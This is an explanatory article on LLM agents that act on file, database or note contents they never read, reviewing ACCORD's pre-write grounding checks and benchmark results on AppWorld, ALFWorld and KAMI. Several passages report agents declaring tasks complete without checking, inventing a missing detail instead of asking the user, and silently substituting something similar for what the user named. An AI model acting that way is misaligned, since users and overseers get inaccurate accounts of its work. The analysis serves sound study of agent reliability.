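# Unverified assumptions about environment content in the actions of LLM agents

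## What it means to act on contents an agent has not read

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a tool call, ordinary software executes the call and returns the result as text, and the model can then use that result to choose its next action. These agents edit code, query databases, answer mail and place orders. One recurrent fault is that an agent finds the right file, table, note or account but acts on it without reading it, relying on a format, value or state that it has only guessed.

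### The loop, reads and writes

The environment is everything the agent's tools can read or change, such as files, databases, apps and accounts. An observation is whatever a tool call returns to the agent. The trajectory of a run, which some researchers call a trace, consists of the task and every action and observation, in order. Trajectories can get long. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says that its coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that the prompt grows as the exchange continues.

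The model chooses each action from its context, written $c_t$ at step $t$. At the start the context holds only the task $\tau$, so $c_0 = (\tau)$. Every step then appends the action $a_t$ and the observation $o_t$ that came back:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t).$$

The symbols come from *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method of the same name for checking an agent's actions before they run. Beyond this context, the model has only what it learned in training, which is very unlikely to have covered a particular user's notes, orders and folders.

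A read action returns information and changes nothing. A lookup is a read action that searches for records matching a description. A write action changes the environment by sending, editing, paying or deleting. Toolmakers already make this distinction. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting tools to models, gives client software one label for whether a tool modifies its environment and another for whether the change is destructive or only adds something. Jiang and colleagues focus on writes because these are typically irreversible and largely decide whether the task succeeds. They also count the agent's declaration that it has finished as a write, which makes sense for tasks whose only product is an answer.

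No agent sees the whole environment. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025), a survey of agent errors, describes this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions without direct sight of the true state. The environment has a true state $s$, each observation gives a partial view of it, and the agent works from a belief state $b$, its running picture of the environment. If $b$ and $s$ differ, the agent cannot notice until an observation shows the difference. It is therefore normal for an agent not to know most of the environment, and this becomes a problem only when an action depends on a part the agent has not seen.

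An unverified assumption is a format, value or state that an action relies on but no earlier observation in the trajectory shows. An action is grounded when earlier observations support its arguments and preconditions. Both terms depend only on the action and the trajectory before it, so anyone with the trajectory can apply them without knowing what happened inside the model.

An agent that acts on contents it has not read may still guess them correctly. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) includes a task in which models had to create two files in a directory that did not exist yet, and the instructions did not say that it was missing. An agent can check for the directory, guess correctly that it has to create it, or assume that it exists and learn otherwise from an error message. Checking and guessing correctly produce the same two files, but only checking produces an observation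 of whether the directory exists before the agent acts.

### A note that lists films

The ACCORD prompt, which Jiang and colleagues published in full, includes a worked example in which the user's friend Christopher has texted to ask for film recommendations. The agent must reply with comma-separated titles from a note in the user's note-taking app. The note is headed "Movie Recommendations" and lists four films: *Interstellar*, *Fight Club*, *The Social Network* and *The Godfather*. Below each title, one line gives the director and another gives the genre.

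Suppose an agent searches the app, gets back the note's name and identifier, and replies without reading the note. The parser below is an invented example, not a run from the experiments; only the note comes from the prompt.

```python
note = apis.simple_note.show_note(note_id=1608)
titles = [line for line in note["content"].splitlines() if line.strip()]
apis.phone.send_text_message(phone_number=christopher,
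                             message=", ".join(titles))
```

The code treats every non-blank line as a title, so it finds thirteen: the heading, the four films, and eight lines of directors and genres. Christopher receives a message that begins with the heading and continues through "Interstellar" to "director: Christopher Nolan". The messaging app accepts any text, so the call succeeds.

Throughout, "not read" means that the contents never reached the model's context. In one sense the program did read the note, since its first line loads the contents, but the model never saw them. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for agents that act by writing code. The observation is what the code prints or the error it raises, while results can also be stored in variables for later use. Text in a variable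 does not enter $c_t$. A single command to print the note before writing the parser would have shown the model the layout.

### When a context is ready for a write

Jiang and colleagues call a context action-ready for a write $w$ when it exposes the affordance, the argument values and the constraints relevant to $w$, and when no element of $w$ contradicts what the context exposes. An affordance is something the environment lets the agent do, such as a call that sends a text message. They state the condition in words. With $N(w)$ for the facts that $w$ needs and $F(c_t)$ for the facts that the context exposes, it becomes

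$$\mathrm{ActionReady}(c_t, w) \iff N(w) \subseteq F(c_t) \ \text{ and } \ w \text{ contradicts nothing in } F(c_t).$$

The reply to Christopher needs the following, assuming the agent had already looked up the messaging tool and his number.

| What the message relies on | Part of the condition | What would show it | In the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call exists that sends a text message | Affordance | The tool's documentation | Yes |
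| The number belongs to Christopher | Argument value | A contact lookup | Yes |
| Each line of the note is a title | Argument value | The text of the note | No |
| Christopher wants the whole list | Constraint | His original message | No |

The last row shows a separate way to fail. Christopher's message in the prompt asks for a film by David Fincher, so the correct reply contains two titles, *Fight Club* and *The Social Network*. An agent that parsed everything correctly but sent all four films would still have failed.

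That row also points to a weakness of the condition as a practical test, because somebody has to work out what belongs in $N(w)$. Oh and colleagues give the case of an agent that has to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees. It confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. By the definition, the context was not action-ready, since the correct payment depended on who had come. The agent had confirmed every requirement on its own list, but a procedure that only confirms listed requirements cannot discover a missing one. Oh and colleagues conclude that an agent should also look for evidence against its action. For facts that no read can settle, *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a look-or-ask standard, under which the agent asks the user.

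### What agents assume

Layout is only one of the things an agent can guess. Stored data also has a schema, that is, its tables, columns, field names and types, and beyond the schema there are the values themselves, the reach of a command and the passage of time. The forms that matter most are these:

- Assumed format: the agent writes a parser for text whose layout it has not seen, as with the film note.
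- Assumed field name or identifier: the code asks for `card_id` where the records hold `payment_card_id`, an example from the categories by which Jiang and colleagues sorted failures.
- Assumed value: the agent filters a table on the region "SW" without looking at how the table writes its regions, as Roig saw Granite 4 Small, an IBM model, do.
- Assumed completeness of a partial result: a lookup returns only the first matching record, and the agent proceeds as if no other record matched.
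- Assumed scope of a command: the agent expects a command to affect one thing and it affects another, or more, for instance because an option of the command does something other than the agent intended.
- Assumed present state of a file: the agent replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file that has shifted by one line since it last looked, an example that Althoubi gives in *Look Before You Leap* (2026).

The case of the stale line numbers differs from the others because the agent did read the file once. But an observation shows only the file's state when the tool returned it. If the file changes afterwards, no observation in the trajectory shows its current state, and the agent edits it assuming, without checking, that the line numbers are still correct.

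### Loud and silent failures

Granite 4 Small made two wrong guesses in Roig's database runs. It queried a table called `orders`, which was actually named `enterprise_orders`, and the database returned an error. In the successful runs, the model then listed the tables, inspected the schema and corrected its query. The other wrong guess was to filter on "SW". That query was valid, so the database returned 0 instead of an error, and the model took 0 as the answer without checking further.

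The wrong table name is a loud failure, a wrong action that returns an error, so the agent can notice it and recover. The filter is a silent failure, which raises no error and leaves a plausible but wrong result. Althoubi makes much the same distinction in a way that lets him count failures. He fixes the intended effect $T$ of an action before anything runs, then compares it with the action's actual effect $R$. If the software refuses the action or the action does not take effect, he records a clean failure, from which the agent can recover. If the action takes effect and $R \neq T$, he records a silent failure.

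Silent failures matter more because an agent relies on tool output to repair its work. An error message prompts the agent to look again, but a 0 or a "message sent" does not. Worse, the wrong result then enters the context as an observation, so later actions that build on it will look grounded to anyone who checks them against the trajectory. Researchers who count error messages also miss every silent failure. To find these failures, they need an independent record of what the correct effect would have been. Althoubi adds that the usual remedies after the fact can miss them too. For example, a software test passes if it does not cover the part of the file that the edit damaged.

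Even when a wrong guess produces a visible error, an agent can waste rounds on more guesses. Roig capped each run at 20 rounds, and in some of the failed runs Granite 4 Small eventually found the correct table name but kept guessing column names, although a single call to the schema tool would have listed them all.

The interface often determines whether a wrong guess raises an error. If the film-note code had tried to read a field named `movies` from the app's response, Python would have raised an error immediately, because the response has no such field. The code instead split the note into lines, which works on any text, so no error revealed that the agent didn't know the note's layout. Althoubi similarly notes that a code edit that quotes the lines it replaces fails to apply if those lines are no longer there, while an edit that gives only line numbers overwrites whatever is now at those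 numbers.

### Overconfidence in conduct

Jiang and colleagues explain the behaviour by arguing that agents treat gathering information as optional when they are confident enough in their prior expectation, even if it fits the current environment badly. Their evidence is a set of failed trajectories, so by confidence they mean something visible in how an agent acts. An agent that skips an easy read acts as it would have if it had seen the contents. It may even write that the note "probably" has one title per line and then send the message anyway, in which case the hedge has no effect on its action.

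Zhao and colleagues have direct evidence that an agent's actions can be inconsistent with what it says about contents it has not read. They gave agents a lookup that returned one record with a note that others might also match. When asked separately, most of the 35 earlier models tested this way acknowledged that more records might exist, but most of those still acted on the one record in most of their runs. Newer models can behave differently when the signal is clear. When Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models were told that two records matched but were shown only one, they opened the second record every time and never went ahead with the action.

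Developers write instructions to keep agents from acting on contents they have not read. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's models up to Claude Fable 5.2, has a sample instruction for coding agents that begins "Never speculate about code you have not opened". For agents that handle payments or records, the guide recommends telling the model to report a check as done only if a tool result in the session showed it before the model acted. The coding instruction is weaker because it allows claims about unread code when the model is "certain of the correct answer", and an overconfident agent can be certain without reading the code.

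### Overlooked facts and misread requests

An agent can also send Christopher the wrong message after reading everything. It might print the note early on, work through many other steps, and then join all thirteen lines into its reply, overlooking the layout that was in its context. Or it might take "my movie recommendations" as an invitation to recommend films of its own choosing. Reading the note would not correct this misreading of the request, because the agent does not think the note matters.

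Zhao and colleagues give a precise way to distinguish overlooking a fact from not having read it. Let $\sigma$ be the set of environment states consistent with what the agent has observed, and let $\varphi$ be the set of states in which some claim holds, such as "every line of the note is a title". The observations confirm the claim if $\sigma \subseteq \varphi$, refute it if $\sigma \cap \varphi = \emptyset$, and otherwise leave it open. An unverified assumption is a claim that an action relies on while it is still open. Overlooking means relying on a claim that the context already refutes. If the agent has only searched for the note, the claim about its lines is still open, but it is refuted once the note is on the screen.

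These three failures need different remedies. Reading more settles an assumption about unread content but does little for an agent that ignores what it has read. That agent needs to be reminded of the decisive fact close to when it writes. An agent that misread the request needs to reread it or ask the user a question. Jiang and colleagues label the three separately, as information the agent never fetched or simply assumed, information it fetched and ignored, and instructions it misunderstood.

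In some borderline cases, an agent both overlooks information it has read and acts on contents it has not. For example, a search may report two matches but display only one. An agent that then acts as if only one record matches has overlooked the reported count. It also has not seen the second record, so it cannot know which of the two the user meant.

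## Personal apps: agents that write before they read

The film note comes from a June 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues, who wanted to count such failures and prevent them. They took failed runs of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on two benchmarks and sorted them by whether the agent had the information it needed when it acted. They then tested ACCORD, which holds back each write until a second agent has checked it.

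### Two simulated environments

AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, simulates a person's everyday apps. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models as agents, lists its nine apps: Amazon, Spotify, Gmail, the payment app Venmo, the to-do list Todoist, SimpleNote, the expense-sharing app Splitwise, a phone and a file system. The agent writes Python code that can call 457 application programming interfaces (APIs), the functions an app offers to other software. The calls read and change 101 database tables holding the data of about 100 invented people. An average task takes about two apps, ten API calls and 50 lines of code. The agent can look up any API in a documentation app, and it ends the run by declaring the task complete.

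The 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios. Each scenario is a template, such as buying a shirt of some colour and size, and its tasks fill in different details. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a later extension of the benchmark, explains that a program prepares the starting data for each task and a set of tests compares the databases before and after the run. The agent passes only if it made every expected change and no unexpected one. The tests catch silent failures because they check the final data, regardless of whether any call returned an error.

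Jiang and colleagues report two percentages. Task Goal Completion (TGC) is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every test. Scenario Goal Completion (SGC) is the share of scenarios in which it solved all three variants, so lucky guesses count for less. If an agent relied on a guess that held in 80% of variants, independently each time, its TGC would be 80% but its SGC only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$. AppWorld's test-normal set has 168 tasks, and its test-challenge set has 417 harder ones that involve apps and APIs absent from the training tasks.

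The other benchmark is ALFWorld, in which the agent types commands to do household chores, such as putting a clean apple on the desk. The opening text lists the places in the room but not what they contain, so the agent often has to open drawers and cabinets to find the object (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020, *ALFWorld*). It may then have to wash, heat or cool the object before putting it in the right place. A command that fails returns only "Nothing happens". Jiang and colleagues tested 109 tasks in rooms that do not occur in the training set. Shridhar and colleagues list 134 such tasks, so the scores may not be comparable with those in other papers.

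### Thirty failures on each benchmark

Jiang and colleagues drew 30 failed runs at random from each benchmark. The runs came from a ReAct agent, a standard design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. For AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 read each run's full log and the benchmark's report of failed tests, then assigned one or more of seven labels. If it assigned several, it had to name one as primary, the cause to fix if only one could be fixed.

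| Label | What went wrong | Category in the results |
|---|---|---|
| A1, no read | The agent never called an API that would have returned the information | Incomplete |
| A2, read but overlooked | It called the right API but ignored the field, filter or row that mattered | Overlooked |
| A3, schema or value assumed | It relied on an identifier, field name or response layout it had never observed | Incomplete |
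| B, reasoning | It had everything it needed but made an error in logic, matching or arithmetic | Other |
| C, API misuse | It used the wrong API, or arguments of the wrong shape | Other |
| D, misinterpretation | It misread the user's instruction | Other |
| E, gave up | It stopped early or ran out of steps | Other |

By primary label, the agent lacked the information it needed in 11 of the 30 AppWorld failures. In 10 others, it had the information but overlooked it, and the remaining 9 had different causes.

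Jiang and colleagues describe two recurring patterns among the failures with missing information. In one, the agent finds a note or record and writes a parser for a layout it has not seen, as with the film note. In the other, it uses only the APIs it already knows. In their example, a user wants a payment card deleted from every app. The agent deletes the card in one app, assumes that no other app stores one, and never looks at the other apps' APIs, which a single call to the documentation app would have listed. Because the deletion succeeds, the agent sees no sign of a problem when it declares the task complete. A test that looks for the card in the other apps would expose the failure.

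*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) more recently measured the effect of working from a partial list of APIs. GPT-5.6 Luna was given difficult test-challenge tasks after a preliminary step had chosen which APIs to show the model. In 12% of the tasks there was strong evidence that this step had left out an API the task needed, and these cases made up 24.3% of all failures. In a related comparison, letting the agent look up missing APIs in the documentation as it worked raised TGC from 51.3% to 58.7%. In this experiment the selection step hid the API, whereas the agent with the payment card could have looked at any time.

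ALFWorld's replies follow fixed phrases, so a script did the labelling there. It searched each log for those phrases and worked out how far the agent had got:

- If the agent never saw the target object, or saw only one where the task needed two, the script recorded missing information.
- If the agent saw enough objects but never picked one up, never cleaned, heated or cooled it as required, or never put it in the right place, the script recorded overlooked information.
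- If the agent completed every stage and the task still failed, the script recorded another cause.

This gave 8 failures with missing information, 20 with overlooked information and 2 others.

### How much the counts establish

Thirty runs are a small sample. For a share $\hat p$ observed in $n$ runs, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

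With $\hat p = 11/30$, the interval runs from 22% to 54%, so missing information could explain anywhere from about a fifth to more than half of GPT-5-mini's AppWorld failures. For the 8 of 30 on ALFWorld, the interval is 14% to 44%. The three AppWorld categories had 11, 10 and 9 failures, too close to rank.

A bigger problem is that all 60 runs were failures. To know how dangerous a guess is, one also needs to know how often the agent guesses and succeeds. Write $U$ for a run that relies on an unverified assumption, $F$ for a failed run and $S$ for a successful one. By Bayes' rule,

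$$P(F \mid U) = \frac{P(U \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(U \mid F)\,P(F) + P(U \mid S)\,P(S)}.$$

Jiang and colleagues did not label successful runs, so their counts don't show whether runs with an assumption fail more often than other runs. GPT-5-mini failed 36.3% of test-normal tasks. Suppose 11 in 30 of those failures involved an assumption. If 5% of successful runs did too, runs with an assumption would fail 81% of the time. But if 11 in 30 successful runs did, runs with an assumption would fail 36% of the time, the same as other runs. The labels do attribute the failures to the missing information, but a model made that attribution.

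Choosing the main cause of a failure is much less clear-cut than checking a log for an API call, and Claude Opus 4.6 made that choice already knowing which tests had failed. Jiang and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. Their totals also leave out runs in which an assumption was only a secondary cause, so 11 may be too low.

The published figures also give A1 and A3 only as a sum. A3 roughly corresponds to a guessed format, field name or value. A1 also covers cases where the agent made no attempt to look, which fits the payment card better. Guessed formats alone therefore probably caused fewer than 11 failures, but the sum doesn't show how many fewer.

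The ALFWorld counts are even weaker evidence about unread contents. An agent that opens one drawer after another until it runs out of steps has assumed nothing, but the script records missing information because the agent never saw the object. If an agent runs out of steps while carrying a clean apple to the desk, the script records that it overlooked something, even though it may not have. These labels mostly record the stage at which a run stopped, so the diagnosis depends on the evidence from AppWorld.

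### A second agent before each write

ACCORD has two parts. One is a set of extra instructions in the main agent's prompt. The other is the grounding agent, a second agent that checks writes. On AppWorld it works as follows:

1. Before any task begins, ACCORD sorts the APIs into reads and writes. AppWorld records the type of web request behind each API, and ACCORD treats the types POST, PUT and DELETE as writes. For environments without such records, a language model classifies each API once from its description.
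2. The main agent proposes its next piece of code. If the code contains no write, it runs as usual.
3. If the code contains a write, which includes declaring the task complete, ACCORD holds it back and passes it to the grounding agent along with the task and the trajectory.
4. The grounding agent copies out every explicit constraint in the task, word for word. It also lists what the code takes for granted, such as which John the user means or whether the shopping cart is empty.
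5. It looks for each item in the trajectory first. For anything the trajectory does not settle, it runs read-only code in the main agent's session, where ACCORD blocks any write.
6. It then approves or rejects the code. Approved code runs. After a rejection, ACCORD removes the attempt from the history and adds the grounding agent's evidence, and the main agent proposes again.

Step 5 addresses both kinds of failure in the diagnosis. Searching the trajectory recovers facts the main agent overlooked, and the new reads supply facts it never had.

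Jiang and colleagues allow the grounding agent to return only evidence, because they want the main agent to correct itself against the environment and not against another model's opinion. The prompt applies this rule loosely. When the grounding agent rejects an action, it tells the main agent which API calls to make and what information to look for. In the prompt's one example of a rejection, a user wants to split a $120 bill equally with three friends, and the main agent is about to send $50. The grounding agent calculates that each share is $30 and rejects the payment. Its message names an API call but also tells the main agent to recalculate the share, which reveals its opinion.

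The mistake in that example is an arithmetic error (label B in the rubric), and the grounding agent finds it without reading anything from the apps. ACCORD can therefore also fix failures unrelated to unread contents, so a higher score alone does not confirm the diagnosis.

Some doubtful writes still get through. The grounding agent is instructed to "default to APPROVE" if it cannot decide after looking. The published algorithm also limits the number of rejections over the whole run, so once that limit is reached, every later write runs even if the grounding agent rejects it. Both rules keep a run from stalling, but they can also let through writes based on unverified assumptions.

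Approving when undecided does little harm on AppWorld, because the instruction and the apps together contain everything a task requires. It would do more harm where only the user knows the missing fact. Chen and colleagues built AppWorld-UL from such tasks, for example by removing the detail that identifies which of several shirts to return. An agent using GPT-5.5 solved 78.1% of them when its prompt included the user's answers and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer. In one recurring error, the agent noticed that a detail was missing and invented it instead of asking. A grounding agent that can only read, and that approves when undecided, could not prevent this error.

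On ALFWorld, ACCORD's grounding agent writes a report before each action instead of giving a verdict. The report covers where the main agent is, what it carries, which objects it has seen and which places it has not visited. The grounding agent can refresh these facts with three harmless commands: look, inventory and examine. Its prompt forbids common-sense inferences, such as that apples are usually in the fridge. The main agent then chooses its action again with the report in its context. In one of the prompt's examples, the task involves a pencil, but the main agent has picked up a pen. The report lists the pencil as not observed and names seven places still to search.

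### Scores with and without ACCORD

Jiang and colleagues compared ACCORD with the plain ReAct agent on AppWorld, using three models. The table gives percentages, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

| Model and test set | TGC, ReAct | TGC, ACCORD | SGC, ReAct | SGC, ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, test-normal | 63.7 | 78.0 (+14.3) | 46.4 | 62.5 (+16.1) |
| GPT-5-mini, test-challenge | 42.0 | 62.6 (+20.6) | 20.9 | 38.9 (+18.0) |
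| Claude-4.5-sonnet, test-normal | 88.1 | 92.3 (+4.2) | 83.9 | 87.5 (+3.6) |
| Claude-4.5-sonnet, test-challenge | 73.4 | 84.2 (+10.8) | 59.7 | 70.5 (+10.8) |
| Qwen3.5-27B, test-normal | 71.4 | 81.5 (+10.1) | 51.8 | 67.9 (+16.1) |
| Qwen3.5-27B, test-challenge | 63.1 | 69.8 (+6.7) | 46.8 | 53.2 (+6.4) |

The paper's introduction overstates some of these gains. It gives Qwen's TGC gain on test-challenge as 16.1 points, but the correct figure is 6.7, and 16.1 is its SGC gain on test-normal. The introduction also puts the gain in every setting at 7.4 points or more, but the table includes TGC gains of 4.2 and 6.7.

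All the gains are positive, but they differ in how firmly the data support them. Treating the two runs on $n$ tasks as independent samples with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a gain has a 95% interval of

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

This comes to 20.6 ± 6.6 points for GPT-5-mini on test-challenge, clearly above zero, and 4.2 ± 6.3 points for Claude-4.5-sonnet on test-normal, which could be due to chance. The calculation is rough because both runs used the same tasks and the variants of a scenario resemble each other.

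With GPT-5-mini, ACCORD helped more on harder tasks. On the easiest of AppWorld's three difficulty levels, the plain agent solved 82% of test-normal tasks and 75% of test-challenge tasks, and ACCORD added 7 and 10 points. On the middle level, ACCORD raised the score from 62% to 83% on test-normal and from 41% to 63% on test-challenge.

On ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini went from 77 to 85 solved tasks out of 109, Qwen3.5-27B from 88 to 96, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 36 to 44. Each model gained eight tasks, or about 7 percentage points. A gain of that size could be due to chance for any one model, but chance is less likely when all three improved.

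Newer models do well on AppWorld without a grounding agent. The best score on Princeton's leaderboard page *AppWorld Challenge*, which dates from the time of GPT-4o, is 30.2%. In a ReAct-style loop, GPT-5.5 reached a TGC of 85.3% and an SGC of 70.6% on the original tasks that Chen and colleagues adapted, which come from 34 test-challenge scenarios. Claude-4.5-sonnet with ACCORD scored about the same on the whole set. Nobody has published labels for GPT-5.5's remaining failures, so it is unknown whether it makes fewer guesses or is right more often when it guesses.

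### What the instructions achieve alone

ACCORD adds instructions for two kinds of behaviour, which Jiang and colleagues tested separately with GPT-5-mini. The inspection prompt tells the agent to look at raw content before writing any parsing logic and not to guess the content's structure. The exploration prompt tells it to list every app's APIs before starting the task.

| Configuration | TGC, test-normal | TGC, test-challenge |
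|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.7 | 42.0 |
| With exploration prompt | 61.9 | not reported |
| With inspection prompt | 69.6 | 54.2 |
| With both prompts | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| With both prompts and the grounding agent | 78.0 | 62.6 |

An instruction to read before parsing is about the simplest remedy available, and it raised GPT-5-mini's score on test-challenge by 12.2 points. The prompt added no tools and no information about the task, so the gain is direct evidence that the model often could have looked first but didn't. The result also measures the effect of the kind of instruction that Anthropic's prompting guide recommends for coding agents.

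Exploration alone did not help, though the drop from 63.7 to 61.9 is only three tasks out of 168 and does not show that it hurt. Jiang and colleagues explain that an agent surveying the apps at the start does not yet know which write it will make, and by the time it makes one, the relevant facts are many steps back. Mao and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.6 Luna, which reached a TGC of 52.0% with short descriptions of all 457 APIs in its context, barely above the 51.3% it reached with a preselected subset. Exploration did help when combined with inspection, especially on test-challenge, where it raised TGC from 54.2% to 60.4%. That fits the payment-card pattern, because an agent gains more from a survey when a task involves unfamiliar apps.

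The prompts account for most of the improvement on both test sets, although Jiang and colleagues regard the grounding agent as the place where grounding happens and the prompts as support. On test-normal, the prompts account for 8.3 of the 14.3 points and the grounding agent for 6.0. On test-challenge, the prompts account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points and the grounding agent for 2.2, or nine tasks out of 417. With margins of error of 9 and 7 points, neither of the grounding agent's gains is distinguishable from chance. The grounding agent might help more if the main agent had not received the prompts, since there would be more gaps to fill, but Jiang and colleagues did not test that configuration.

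### Critique without new observations

One alternative is to have the agent reconsider each write by itself. In Self-Refine, one model generates an answer, gives feedback on it and revises it (*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, 2026). Jiang and colleagues adapted this method to revise each proposed write before running it. On AppWorld, GPT-5-mini's TGC fell from 63.7% to 60.1% on test-normal and from 42.0% to 40.1% on test-challenge. Its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 70.6% to 62.4%. The AppWorld losses are small enough to be due to chance, but self-critique improved none of the three results and required extra model calls.

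Part of the reason follows from the definitions. Let $\sigma$ again be the set of environment states consistent with what the agent has observed. A read that returns $o$ rules out some of these states:

$$\sigma' = \{\, s \in \sigma : \text{the read would return } o \text{ in state } s \,\}.$$

A critique returns no observation, so $\sigma' = \sigma$. If the claim that every line of the note is a title was open before the critique, it is still open afterwards, however carefully the model reasons. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) makes the related point that asking a language model to revise its own answer gives it no information that conflicts with that answer. In the paper's experiments, the revision behaved like a fresh attempt.

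This explains why self-critique cannot settle an open claim, but not why it would lower scores. Self-critique could still catch facts that the agent has overlooked. By the script's labels, overlooked information accounted for two thirds of the ALFWorld failures, yet ALFWorld is where Self-Refine lost the most. Jiang and colleagues read the revised trajectories and found a further cause. The model often made new false assumptions about the environment and then confidently rejected actions on that basis, including some that were correct.

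*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of damage in reasoning tasks. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on about three quarters of those problems, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Scores rose when the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. The models are three years old and the problems did not involve inspecting an environment, so the study supports the mechanism but does not measure rates in current agents.

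*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models named and rejected a false claim of their own more often when the identical text appeared to come from an outside source, even with no new evidence. Lack of information is therefore not the only obstacle to self-correction. ACCORD's rejections also reach the main agent from outside, so some of their benefit may come from their outside source rather than from the reads behind them. Jiang and colleagues did not test a grounding agent with the same prompt but no access to the apps, which would separate the two effects. However, presenting a claim as external has limits. The models in *The Self-Correction Illusion* could often work out the right answer themselves, which an agent cannot do when the answer depends on the layout of a note it has not read.

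Checks that use new observations can also do harm. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of interrupting agents on AppWorld and two other benchmarks, using Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. One method asked the agent to reflect, and another had a critic test the agent's work in a copy of the environment and allowed it to stay silent if it found nothing wrong. On AppWorld runs that had originally succeeded, interrupting at a random point lowered the average score under all four methods, by as much as 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that drop may be chance, since a successful run can only stay level or get worse when the agent repeats its later steps. Still, ACCORD also checks the writes in successful runs, and its scores show only the net effect of its checks. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many correct writes the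 grounding agent rejected.

### More reads, and more tokens

With ACCORD, the share of reads among GPT-5-mini's API calls rose from 70.4% to 82.7% on test-normal (from about 2.4 reads per write to 4.8) and from 88.2% to 95.3% on test-challenge. The difference appeared early in a run. By the second write on test-normal, the agent had made an average of 13.2 reads with ACCORD and 8.0 without it.

The higher share of reads is weaker support for Jiang and colleagues' diagnosis than they suggest. They treat it as direct support because agents that read more also succeeded more. But ACCORD's prompt calls for more reads, and the grounding agent can only read and block writes, so the share would rise even if the extra reads were useless. The 12.2-point gain on test-challenge from the inspection prompt alone is better evidence.

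ACCORD also costs more to run. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the grounding agent adds read calls and model calls for every write, which raises the number of tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) per task, but they do not say by how much. Without that figure, it is hard to judge whether the method is worth using, because the same money might buy a stronger model or more attempts. Nobody has compared ACCORD with an alternative of equal cost. Huang and colleagues compared two methods that used the same number of responses to mathematics problems. Debate among several copies of a model raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0% with nine responses, but a simple majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest training the main agent to make ACCORD's checks itself, which would remove the need for the second agent.

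## Databases and CSV files: guessed tables, columns and values

Jiang and colleagues labelled only failed runs, so their counts cannot show how often a guess turns out right. Roig also read successful runs, in a December 2025 study for Kamiwaza AI, which built the benchmark. Many of its tasks involve databases or CSV files, which are plain-text tables with commas between the values. An agent can guess the name of a table or column, or how a column records values.

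### Nine hundred runs read by hand

The benchmark is the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), a set of 19 routine tasks. Each task is a template that a program fills with new names, numbers and data for every run, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Roig chose ten templates and three models: Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. For each combination of template and model, Roig drew 30 runs at random from about 240, for a total of 900.

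The agent had 29 tools, including ones to list a database's tables, return its schema, run a query and execute Python code. It could call only one tool in each of its 20 rounds. None of the three models used a thinking mode, in which a model writes out extended reasoning before it acts.

Roig had no fixed categories at the start, but noted patterns that recurred from run to run and then grouped the failures into four archetypes:

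- Premature action without grounding: the agent guesses a table name, column name or value that it could have looked up.
- Over-helpfulness under uncertainty: something the user named does not exist, and the agent puts something similar in its place.
- Sensitivity to context pollution: the agent works irrelevant data into its answer because the data is in its context.
- Fragile execution under load: the agent produces malformed tool calls or endless repetition, often after several errors or after copying a large file into its code.

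Premature action is the archetype that concerns contents the agent has not read. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) classifies the errors of agents that convert neuroscience data. It has a similar category for wrong assumptions about what the data contains or means, which agents make without checking the raw data, its metadata or the analysis code.

Six of Roig's ten templates involve tables of data. The numbers below are successful runs out of 30.

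| Template | Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q401 | Count the customers in one CSV file and average their ages | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Q402 | Answer six questions from four CSV files | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Q403 | Find the one relevant CSV file among four and total some orders | 2 | 21 | 30 |
| Q501 | Answer one question from a database with four tables | 13 | 28 | 30 |
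| Q502 | Answer six questions from a database with the same schema | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Q503 | Answer one question from six tables, three of them irrelevant | 19 | 19 | 20 |

These counts include every kind of failure. Granite failed all 30 runs of Q401, where it typically read the file into its context and then estimated the average age instead of computing it in Python.

### One query, three guesses

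In Q501, the user wants to know how many orders above a certain amount came from customers in a certain region. With 15,000 and "Southwest" filled in, a correct query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM enterprise_orders
WHERE ORD_AMT > 15000
  AND CUST_REF IN (SELECT CUST_ID
                   FROM enterprise_customers
                   WHERE LOC_CD = 'Southwest')
```

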